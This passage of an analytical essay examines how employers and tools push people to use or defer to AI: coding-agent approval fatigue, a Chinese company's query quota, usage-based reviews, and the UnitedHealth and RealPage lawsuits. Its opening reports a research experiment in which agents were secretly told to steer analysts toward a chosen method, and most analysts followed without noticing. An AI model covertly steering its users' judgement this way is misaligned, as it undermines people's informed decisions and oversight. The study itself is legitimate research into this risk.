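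If programmers let agents act without approval because of fatigue, better design could give them back some control without making them read every command. For instance, they could approve a plan at the start and then see only the few actions that depart from it. Users already reject plans often enough to suggest that they read them. Such a design would matter less to programmers who have weighed the risks and prefer to let the agent work alone.

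Mistaken beliefs are harder to correct, because people may not notice that they have delegated anything. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms was working. At four points, they had to choose between two reasonable methods. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one of the two, chosen at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the method the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their choice 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other method, but 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them. Yet 52 per cent of those who answered a later questionnaire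 thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Because both methods were reasonable, the analysts lost little by deferring to the agent, and it had less influence on their final recommendation than on their methods. They kept the right to decide throughout, so strictly speaking this was advice, not delegation. But the agent seems to have held much of the real authority over the choice of methods, and a record of who approved what would not have shown this.

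None of these studies shows that anyone threatened programmers to make them approve commands without reading them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* names delivery pressure as another possible cause of fatigue besides the prompts, and programmers seldom set their own deadlines. If a manager plans the week assuming that an agent will do half the work, a programmer may not have time to read what the agent asks her to approve, even if her employer has never required her to use AI.

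## A company that required its staff to use AI

Some employers require their staff to use AI. In March 2025, a large Chinese medical-device company gave all its employees outside production access to an AI assistant, and a month later it ordered them to use it. For *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues obtained the text and time of every query the employees sent, which let them see in detail how people responded.

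The company had built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and adapted it to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to put together a profile and a sales pitch in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand. Yet in the first month only 14.8 per cent of employees sent it any queries.

On 31 March, the chief executive's office told about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month, or roughly ten per working day. Anyone who missed the target would get a formal warning the first time. Those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. This was a threat to make people worse off, so it counts as coercion in the narrow sense for those who complied because of it.

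### How staff reached 200

By the end of April, 46 per cent of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1 per cent had. Because the rule applied to every branch at once, there is no comparison group, and some of these employees might have tried the assistant anyway. But the number of first-time users rose sharply just as the rule took effect. The other 41 per cent had never used it after three months of the mandate. They may have thought the fine was worth risking, or doubted that anyone would collect it.

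Most staff who used the assistant did little more than the rule required. In a typical month under the 200-query target, 12 per cent of active users sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. People who used a tool only when it helped them would not stop at the same round number. Staff also put off many of their queries until the last few days of the month, when each working day accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the month's queries, compared with about 3 per cent early in the month.

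Gong and colleagues classed 31 per cent of the queries as repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same employee had already sent that month. To find off-task queries, they used an AI model that was given each person's job, and its labels agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. The true share of pointless queries was probably higher, because these methods would have missed new, job-related questions whose answers the employee never read.

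### Branches that cut the target at different times

Branches reported that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to produce. In July, headquarters halved the target to 100 without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, so some branches applied it immediately while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. This created a natural experiment in which people at the same company, with the same assistant, faced different targets in the same month.

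Gong and colleagues analysed it with a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing a branch before and after its switch would not be enough, because staff might send fewer queries in July for other reasons, such as holidays. Nor would it be enough to compare a branch that switched with one that didn't, because staff at one of them may always have been keener on AI. The method combines the two comparisons. Suppose employees at a branch that switches go from 100 queries a month to 60, while those at a branch that keeps the old target go from 90 to 80. The second branch suggests that queries would have fallen by 10 anyway, so the estimated effect of the switch is

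$$(60-100)-(80-90) = -30.$$

This works only if both groups of branches would have changed by the same amount without the switch. Nobody can check that directly, but usage in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it switched. Before the switch, 51 per cent of staff were active users at branches that later switched, compared with 39 per cent at the others. With so few branches, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

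| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer | 42.9 to 16.9 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer | 33.1 to 19.0 fewer |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | 2.7 fewer | 14.2 fewer to 7.5 more |
| Sales (salespeople only) | 7% higher | 1% to 14% higher |

The total number of queries fell by 30 per cent relative to the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. Work-related queries changed little overall because some employees sent fewer and others sent more. Employees who had previously sent close to 200 queries in at least one month cut about 39 repeated or off-task queries and 20 work-related ones. The rest cut about 13 repeated or off-task queries and sent 14 more work-related ones. The first group's cuts suggest that many work-related queries had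 also served only to fill the quota. Employees who had tried the assistant before it was required cut back more than the others did, which suggests that the mandate had led even willing users to pad their query counts.

The rise in sales is the most surprising result and the least certain. It comes from only eight branches, with more than 500 salespeople, though it did not depend on any single branch. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople spent less time filling the quota, asked better questions, or no longer had to catch up at the end of the month. But a calculation from other figures in the paper gives a much smaller gain. Each repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025 per cent lower sales, and salespeople sent about 28 fewer of them, which would raise sales by about 0.7 per cent. The true effect may therefore be near the bottom of the plausible range, unless the lower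 quota helped in some way that query counts don't capture, such as by improving morale.

### Use that remained under the lower target

The company ran only a partial lifted-pressure test. It lowered the requirement from 200 queries to 100, but staff who sent fewer still risked a fine. The spike in users who exactly met the target moved to the new number, with 11 per cent of active users sending exactly 100 queries. The experiment shows that much of the use between 100 and 200 queries was padding, but not how many of the first 100 queries staff would have sent voluntarily.

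There are some hints that employees became willing users. A quarter of active users sent more than 110 queries under the lower target, while only 5 per cent had sent more than 220 under the higher one. These people did more than the company required, although some may still have been aiming at 200 out of habit. Queries that scored highest for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 per person per month. Dropping the target altogether at some branches would have shown whether the mandate had made reluctant employees willing or only made them appear so.

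### AI use in reviews and promotions

Few employers are known to fine people for not using AI, but many put some pressure on staff to use it. In AI Resume Builder's September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies, 58 per cent required at least some of their staff to use AI, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026). Microsoft told staff in a 2025 memo that using AI was "no longer optional" and urged managers to consider it in evaluations, according to IT Pro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad*.

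In February 2026, Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 workers, began counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and told them that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption". The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, reports exemptions for staff in 12 European countries and those working on American federal contracts. Two people familiar with the change criticised the tools, and one said they would "quit immediately" if the policy applied to them. Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, covers several technology companies, which often describe their policies more mildly than employees do.

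| Company | What reporters found | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Log-ins count towards promotion to leadership | Serving clients well requires the latest tools |
| Google | Some reviews of software engineers consider AI use | Managers may consider it but don't have to |
| Amazon | Managers in its cloud business see engineers' AI use on a dashboard and consider it for promotions | It focuses on adoption and on sharing good practice |
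| Meta | The review system takes AI use into account | Reviews depend on the impact of the tools, not on usage |
| Salesforce | A dashboard tracks staff's progress with AI | No one has to meet a specific AI target, but use and performance are intertwined |

It is often unclear whether a company has threatened anyone. A manager at Accenture who expected promotion on merit may see the new condition as a threat, while the firm can present it as an offer. At Amazon, usage officially does not count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers look at it anyway, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees who believe this have a reason to inflate their usage even if managers ignore it.

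Some workers did inflate their AI use. Companies usually measure this use in tokens, the small units of text that models process, and "tokenmaxxing" means using as many as possible to look productive. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of token use, and some staff left AI agents running for hours to climb it, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) mentions research in which some workers exaggerated their AI skills for fear of losing their jobs.

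Several companies have since reduced the pressure. In May 2026, Amazon closed a staff-built leaderboard, and a senior vice president told employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (Mint, *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*). In its October guidelines for engineers, Amazon still put AI at the centre of software development but warned that using more tokens does not mean delivering more value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). Cost was another reason for restraint. AT&T began limiting some employees' access to a coding assistant, and Meta was reportedly reining in spending on AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*).

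In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used token dashboards, among other measures, to decide whom to lay off. They argued that this penalised people on medical or family leave, who could not build up any usage. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, had made the decisions, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. In September, Meta removed "usage of AI" from its review guidance. Some employees told WIRED that they no longer felt pressured to use AI where it made no sense, while a spokesperson said that Meta had always judged people by their impact. Both accounts could be sincere, since staff can feel pressure that management did not intend. Comparing usage before and after the change would help show how much of the earlier use was due to that pressure.

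### Secret use and hidden reluctance

Employees also use AI when their employer forbids it. The design-software company Autodesk at first blocked some coding tools, and its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, told the Wall Street Journal that employees were using them "stealthily". Joshua Brown, a security chief interviewed by IT Brew, expects staff to turn to unapproved tools whenever security rules make the approved ones too hard to use. These workers risk trouble by using AI, so their employer's policy can't be what pressures them to use it, although deadlines or ambitious colleagues might.

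Two executives' remarks don't show how common this is, but they suggest that staff who resist a mandate may object to the particular tool rather than to AI. Accenture's critics called some of the required tools "broken slop generators", while Autodesk's programmers had picked their own. If so, a mandate may mostly move people from tools they like to tools the company has approved, which some security specialists consider a good reason for a mandate.

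In other workplaces, people use AI less than would benefit their work because they worry about how it looks. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". After choosing a category, each worker saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. The workers knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. Their own first answers were right about 55 per cent of the time, and no worker alone was more accurate than the AI.

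The workers also knew that a personnel specialist would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. They knew she had to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI. She saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two thirds, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched on 30.5 per cent of images when she couldn't see how often they did so and on 26.2 per cent when she could, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Half of the workers whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist had been assured of their good record, but this made no difference.

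Their fear had some basis. When Almog later paid some of them to rate how well other workers would do, they marked workers down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. Other evidence suggests they worried about seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. When choosing a trait for public feedback on their profile, 25.8 per cent of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use picked confidence in their judgement, compared with 11.9 per cent of the others.

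Almog's model of the decision applies to mandates too. Let $p$ be how likely a worker thinks her own answer is to be right, and let $\kappa$ be the chance that the AI's answer is right. If she cares only about accuracy, she should switch when $p$ is at most $\kappa$. If the person evaluating her also penalises AI use, she switches only when

$$p \le \kappa - \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy. With $\kappa = 0.85$ and $\lambda = 0.10$, a worker who is 80 per cent sure of her answer keeps it, although the AI is more likely to be right. If the evaluator rewards AI use instead, $\lambda$ is negative. At $\lambda = -0.10$, a worker who is 90 per cent sure gives up her answer for a worse one. Either way, her accuracy suffers because she is thinking about how her use of AI will look.

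The experiment measured only the first of these mistakes, in a half-hour task for an employer that had not said it wanted more AI use. At a company that counts log-ins, staff would have reason to make the second. Rewards for frequent AI use seem to be common. The work platform monday.com commissioned a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore. According to The Business Times' *Performance appraisals*, 87 per cent of them had changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 75 per cent rewarded how often people used AI and 63 per cent gave more weight to critical thinking.

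### When compelled use becomes compelled delegation

The medical-device company required its staff to use AI, but not to delegate decisions to it. Before the target fell, more than nine in ten queries were for information or advice, and employees could ignore every answer. A salesperson could send 200 questions and still decide for herself which hospital to visit and what to offer. Logging in at Accenture doesn't settle any decision either. But a mandate can prepare people to delegate by giving them practice with a system and making it part of their routine.

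An employer that requires staff to use AI could also force them to delegate decisions to it by changing what it measures. If the company had required salespeople to let the assistant send 200 price quotes a month without their approval, they could have met the target only by giving up the decision. Less obviously, an employer could set workloads that leave no time for checking, which would put staff in the position of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior. It could also punish people for departing from an algorithm's decision. Two lawsuits concern this kind of pressure.

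A company can also require staff to use AI by removing the alternative. Salesforce employees can now request paid leave only through an AI agent. They still decide when they want a holiday, so they have delegated little beyond the paperwork. But if the agent also approved or refused requests, the company would have delegated that decision, and employees could no longer ask a person to make it.

Employers can push for more AI use while tightening human control. Amazon aimed to have more than 80 per cent of its developers use AI every week. But after a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools, it decided to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). How much control this preserves depends on how many changes each engineer has to review.

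## Two lawsuits over pressure to follow an algorithm

An employer can give staff the right to overrule an algorithm and still punish them for doing so. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, did this to staff who managed patients' care after hospital stays. In a second dispute, the US Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, of pressing landlords to accept its recommendations. In both cases people kept formal authority, but the two sides disagree about who held it in practice. No court has ruled on whether the main allegations in either case are true.

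### The 1 per cent target

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The plans can pay for patients who need daily skilled care to recover in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth has used naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020, to manage these nursing facility stays since July 2019. A naviHealth program called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients.

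Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projection, even when a patient needed more care. Both allegations rely on reporting by the medical news site STAT.

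If nH Predict projects a stay of 20 days, one per cent of that is less than five hours, so a target that applied to each patient would leave staff almost no discretion. A target for the average across many patients would leave slightly more. An employee with 50 patients and a projected total of 1,000 days could go over by 10 days, so one patient who needed two extra weeks would put her past the limit unless other patients left earlier than projected.

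UnitedHealth says that nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and facilities and can approve care. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for patients' return home and to help choose when to review their cases.

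In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the allegations about the target and the discipline. If the company is right, nobody has delegated coverage decisions to nH Predict in the strict sense.

But the tool could influence who loses coverage even if only physicians issue denials. If a coordinator reviews a patient on day 14 instead of day 20 because nH Predict projected 14 days, the coordinator will ask sooner whether the patient can leave. A coordinator who also fears losing her job when stays run long has a reason to refer doubtful cases instead of approving them. Even if the medical directors judge every case honestly, the tool and the target would have helped to select the cases they see. With about 16 coordinators for each medical director, the physicians depend heavily on that selection.

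If coordinators faced a target with penalties, their agreement with the projections would be much weaker evidence that the tool is good, and those who complied because of the threat would have been coerced in the narrow sense.

### What the court has decided so far

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on many of the questions raised, including whether a patient was entitled to more care. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims, and a court can check whether the company did so without deciding what care any patient needed. In June 2025, Tunheim refused to reconsider and confirmed that the contract claims cover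 only breaches of those documents.

The surviving claims therefore concern who made the decisions, not how good the decisions were. UnitedHealth could lose even if nH Predict were more accurate than any physician, because the company had promised its members that a person would decide. If physicians really did make the decisions, UnitedHealth could win even if the tool were often wrong.

The plaintiffs then asked for internal records, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted many of their requests on 9 March 2026. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) covers documents on how nH Predict works, what benefits the company expected from it, and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It also covers evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017.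 UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it was not yet using the tool. Elkins disagreed because a change in incentives or discipline when UnitedHealth began using the tool could be evidence for the plaintiffs.

She refused to order the release of the source code or of disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees. She also left the central question, whether nH Predict decides coverage, for later in the case. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that after the order, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum repeated that physicians, "not AI", determine medical necessity.

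Elkins's order cites a 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This suggests that the algorithm may have increased denials, but UnitedHealth adopted the company and its tool together, so the rise could be due to stricter management unrelated to the algorithm. Denial rates at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals could help separate the two explanations, because naviHealth manages stays there without nH Predict. If denials rose just as much in those hospitals, the tool was probably not the cause. The plaintiffs may have trouble making this comparison, because Elkins ruled that documents about UnitedHealth's policies and practices at those hospitals were not relevant to their claims.

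UnitedHealth says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using nH Predict when reviewing requests for care that had not yet begun, but that they still use it for stays already under way. This may allow another comparison. If refusals of new requests fell after that date, with no similar fall for continuing stays, that would suggest the tool had made a difference.

The case is still far from a verdict. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It matters because the plaintiffs seek damages partly for overpayment. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members would have paid less for their insurance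 if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised review.

In May, Elkins (2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask that the case go ahead on behalf of all affected members, and aimed for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. But in September she told both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines.

### Why reversed denials don't give an error rate

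The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients challenge them, which UnitedHealth denies. On this basis they claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time, a figure news reports often repeat. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If the reversal and appeal rates were both right, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and nobody would know how many of the other 998 denials were mistaken.

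The 0.2 per cent figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Federal investigators found that, for skilled nursing requests processed by naviHealth, insurers overturned 97 per cent of the denials that patients appealed.

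Let $a$ be the share of denials that patients appeal, $R$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $w$ the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake, the share of all denials that were wrong is

$$aR + (1-a)w.$$

With $a = 0.12$ and $R = 0.8$, this is 9.6 per cent if no unappealed denial was wrong and 97.6 per cent if all of them were. The true figure depends mostly on who appeals. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so unappealed denials would be wrong less often than appealed ones. But the sickest patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to fight an insurer. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the original denial was a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent records that the insurer had not seen.

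Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be the error rate of nH Predict. Suppose the tool makes projections for 1,000 patients, the insurer ends coverage early for 100 of them, 12 appeal and 10 win. The reversal rate is 83 per cent, but only 10 of the 1,000 projections have been identified as mistakes. There may be many more, including projections that were too long, which patients have no reason to appeal against.

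If staff have to keep patients' stays close to the algorithm's projection, actual stays will match projected ones however bad the projection is. The alleged pressure would therefore spoil the most obvious test of the algorithm's performance, which is to compare the two. A fair test would need patients whose insurer and carers never saw the projection.

The reversals are still good evidence that insurers refuse a lot of care they should pay for. Patients appealed 12 per cent of the 3.2 million refusals, or 384,000, and won more than 300,000 of those appeals in a single year. The reversals are much weaker evidence of how many refusals were due to an algorithm.

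### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage sells software, including YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, that recommends rents to landlords and the companies that manage their flats. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them.

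Such information could be valuable to a landlord with ten empty flats. Normally she can't tell whether nearby buildings also have empty flats, so she may cut her rent to be safe. A program with data showing that those buildings are nearly full can recommend that she wait. If it gives neighbouring landlords similar advice, tenants lose the lower rent they might otherwise have got because of her uncertainty.

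In the Justice Department's account, a property manager could accept or override each recommendation, but RealPage made accepting easier. A feature called auto-accept put recommendations within preset limits into effect without anyone's approval, and the department alleged that RealPage encouraged landlords to use it. This was the part of the system that delegated decisions in the strict sense. Managers who wanted to override a recommendation had to give a reason. RealPage's pricing advisers reviewed these decisions with them, and an adviser who disagreed could take the matter to the manager's superior.

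RealPage and its critics disagree about how often landlords accepted its recommendations. A 2022 ProPublica investigation first drew wide attention to RealPage, and legal experts said the company's methods could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Former employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of the recommendations. RealPage has replied that landlords accepted far fewer than its critics alleged, were always free to refuse, and were never punished for refusing.

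Even an acceptance rate of 90 per cent would be as hard to interpret as programmers' approval rates, and landlords may also accept recommendations because they expect their competitors to do so. A low rate wouldn't clear RealPage either, because a manager who always charges $20 less than the recommendation never accepts it, but it still largely determines the rent she charges.

### The settlement and the cases that continue

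RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. According to the Justice Department, RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' private data when the software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old, and not on leases still in force;
- stop using models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned rents between competing users;
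- stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and stop discussing pricing strategies at its meetings with them;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court, and help the government in its case against landlords.

The terms also bar RealPage from requiring landlords to accept its recommendations. This would probably change little by itself, since RealPage says landlords could already refuse. The rules on data go further because they change the recommendations. Even a landlord who accepted every recommendation would no longer be following advice based on her neighbours' current private figures.

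A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no penalty, admitted no wrongdoing and had already made the required changes to its platform (The Real Deal, 2025, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*). A group that favours stricter enforcement criticised the terms, but the government told the court that they fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). The state's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in and around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

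Renters brought a separate lawsuit. On 15 October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth $359.9 million between the renters and 41 landlords and management companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, but no court has found that rents were too high by those amounts.

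### Pressure on staff and pressure on customers

If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, the company pressed its staff to follow an algorithm for the company's benefit. A care coordinator's only gain when a patient goes home on the projected day is that she keeps her job. She can't choose a different tool, and the patients who suffer when a projection is wrong had no say in its use.

RealPage's customers were in a much stronger position. A landlord who disliked the recommendations could stop paying for them, and benefited from any increase in rents. Having to justify a refusal is a nuisance, but it is much less serious than the threat of dismissal. RealPage also did not control access to tenants, as an online marketplace might control access to buyers, so it is hard to argue that it coerced the landlords.

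However, the person who sets a building's rents may be a manager rather than the landlord. If a pricing adviser takes a disagreement to the manager's boss, the manager may worry about her job, much as a care coordinator would. A property company could therefore adopt the software voluntarily and welcome the advisers because they pressed its own staff to follow the recommended rents.

### Software that does better when rivals use it

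It may seem strange that a vendor would have to press customers to do something profitable. A small example shows how this can happen. Two landlords own similar buildings in the same town. If one charges $p$ and her rival charges $r$, both in hundreds of dollars a month, the number of flats she lets is

$$q = 144 - 5p + r.$$

The landlord loses five tenants if she raises her rent by $100 and gains one if her rival does the same. Her running costs don't depend on how many flats she lets.

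| Her rent | Rival's rent | Flats she lets | Her monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 | $1,600 | 80 | $128,000 |
| $1,800 | $1,600 | 70 | $126,000 |
| $1,600 | $1,800 | 82 | $131,200 |
| $1,800 | $1,800 | 72 | $129,600 |

Without software, both landlords charge $1,600, which is the best either can do given what the other charges. Suppose both buy a program that recommends $1,800, and both accept. Each earns $1,600 more a month. A landlord who compares this year's accounts with last year's will conclude that the program sets rents better than she did. But if she had been the only one to accept, she would have lost $2,000 a month. She gains only because her rival also raised his rent, and the extra money comes from the tenants.

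This complicates the performance test, because the result depends on whether the rival landlord also uses the program. If she tried it alone at one building, she would lose income and the program would fail. It passes if she compares her income before and after both landlords adopted it. The bidding game between haulage firms showed the reverse pattern, since a trial at one firm produced a gain that disappeared when its rival bought the same system.

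The example also explains the pressure to follow the algorithm. Once her rival charges $1,800, the landlord can earn an extra $1,600 a month by dropping her own rent back to $1,600. Her rival is tempted to do the same, and if both do, rents return to their original level. Each would therefore like the other to have an adviser who discourages overrides, and might accept one herself in return. Both would also vote against a ban on the software, so the common-ban test would miss the harm to tenants.

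Real rent software could also earn landlords money without weakening competition. It might predict better than a manager how many tenants will leave in June, or detect a fall in demand sooner and cut the rent before flats stand empty. These forecasts could improve as more landlords contribute data. Coordination would raise income most in cities where many landlords use the software, but better forecasts could produce the same pattern, so the pattern wouldn't prove coordination.

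The settlement may help distinguish these explanations, because RealPage can no longer use competitors' current private data. If its customers still earn more than similar landlords who don't use it, even where few of their neighbours are customers, the software is probably good at setting rents. If the advantage has gone, it came from the shared data, either because that data improved the forecasts or because it kept landlords' rents close to each other's. Since RealPage changed its software before the settlement, a researcher would have to start the comparison from those changes, not from the judge's approval.

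## Why firms adopt AI and what they gain from it

Landlords who bought rent-setting software expected it to raise their income, and most companies presumably expect the same of AI in general. But surveys from late 2025 and 2026 found that most firms used AI and reported little or no effect on productivity or profits. Competitors may be pushing these firms to adopt AI, though firms also have other reasons to buy a technology before it raises profits.

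### Widespread use, small reported gains

The best survey evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University. It surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 per cent of firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not changed their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said the same of employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent.

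Those three years began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so for most of that time firms were using chatbots, not agents that can carry out long tasks. The answers are therefore weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do for a company.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of 1,719 people, which the consulting firm McKinsey conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their company was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But 37 per cent of all respondents credited AI with any increase in operating profit, about the same share as before. Only 6 per cent credited it with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and called its value significant, while 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive.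 Profits from AI had therefore not become noticeably more common, even though models had improved greatly over the year. Models have improved again since June.

Estimates of how many firms use AI at all depend heavily on the question.

| Survey | When | What counted as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, old wording | October 2025 | Producing goods or services with AI in the past two weeks | 10% |
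| US Census Bureau, new wording | April 2026 | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Currently using some AI technology | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May to June 2026 | Regularly using AI in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The Census Bureau's figure had already reached about 18 per cent by December 2025, so most of the increase came from the new wording. Results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues point out that the Census Bureau often hears from employees who may not know what the whole firm does. They add that paid online surveys, in which they include McKinsey's from 2025, can attract people who pretend to be executives. They did not pay their own American and British respondents, and recruited them by telephone to confirm who they were.

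### Profits at large American companies

Company accounts are harder to embellish than survey answers. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (July 2026, updated November 2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues compared the profits of about 500 of America's largest listed companies with how far each had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to score adoption from what the companies wrote about AI in their annual reports to the financial regulator. Scores ran from 1, for no sign of current use, to 5, for AI deeply embedded across the business. In 2025, 11 per cent of companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4.

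Companies in the early stages of AI adoption had profit margins 1 to 3 percentage points lower than companies without AI, while deep adopters' margins were about 6 points higher. Yu and colleagues describe this as a J-curve, in which a firm pays for data systems and reorganisation before it benefits. They found no matching gain in productivity, as revenue per employee was 4 to 5 per cent lower at companies exploring or piloting AI and no different at deep adopters.

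Yu and colleagues warn, with good reason, that none of this shows cause and effect. The average margin in their data was 12 per cent, so 6 points would be a very large gain for AI to have produced. Profitable companies can also afford more AI. Some of the top scorers, such as the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom, sell equipment that other companies need for AI, so part of their profit comes from other firms' adoption. Outside the technology sector, only 19 firms were in the most advanced stage. The early dip was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared companies with others in the same sector and year. The scores also depend on how companies describe themselves. Apple, for example, scored 1 in all ten years.

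### Reasons to buy before the returns arrive

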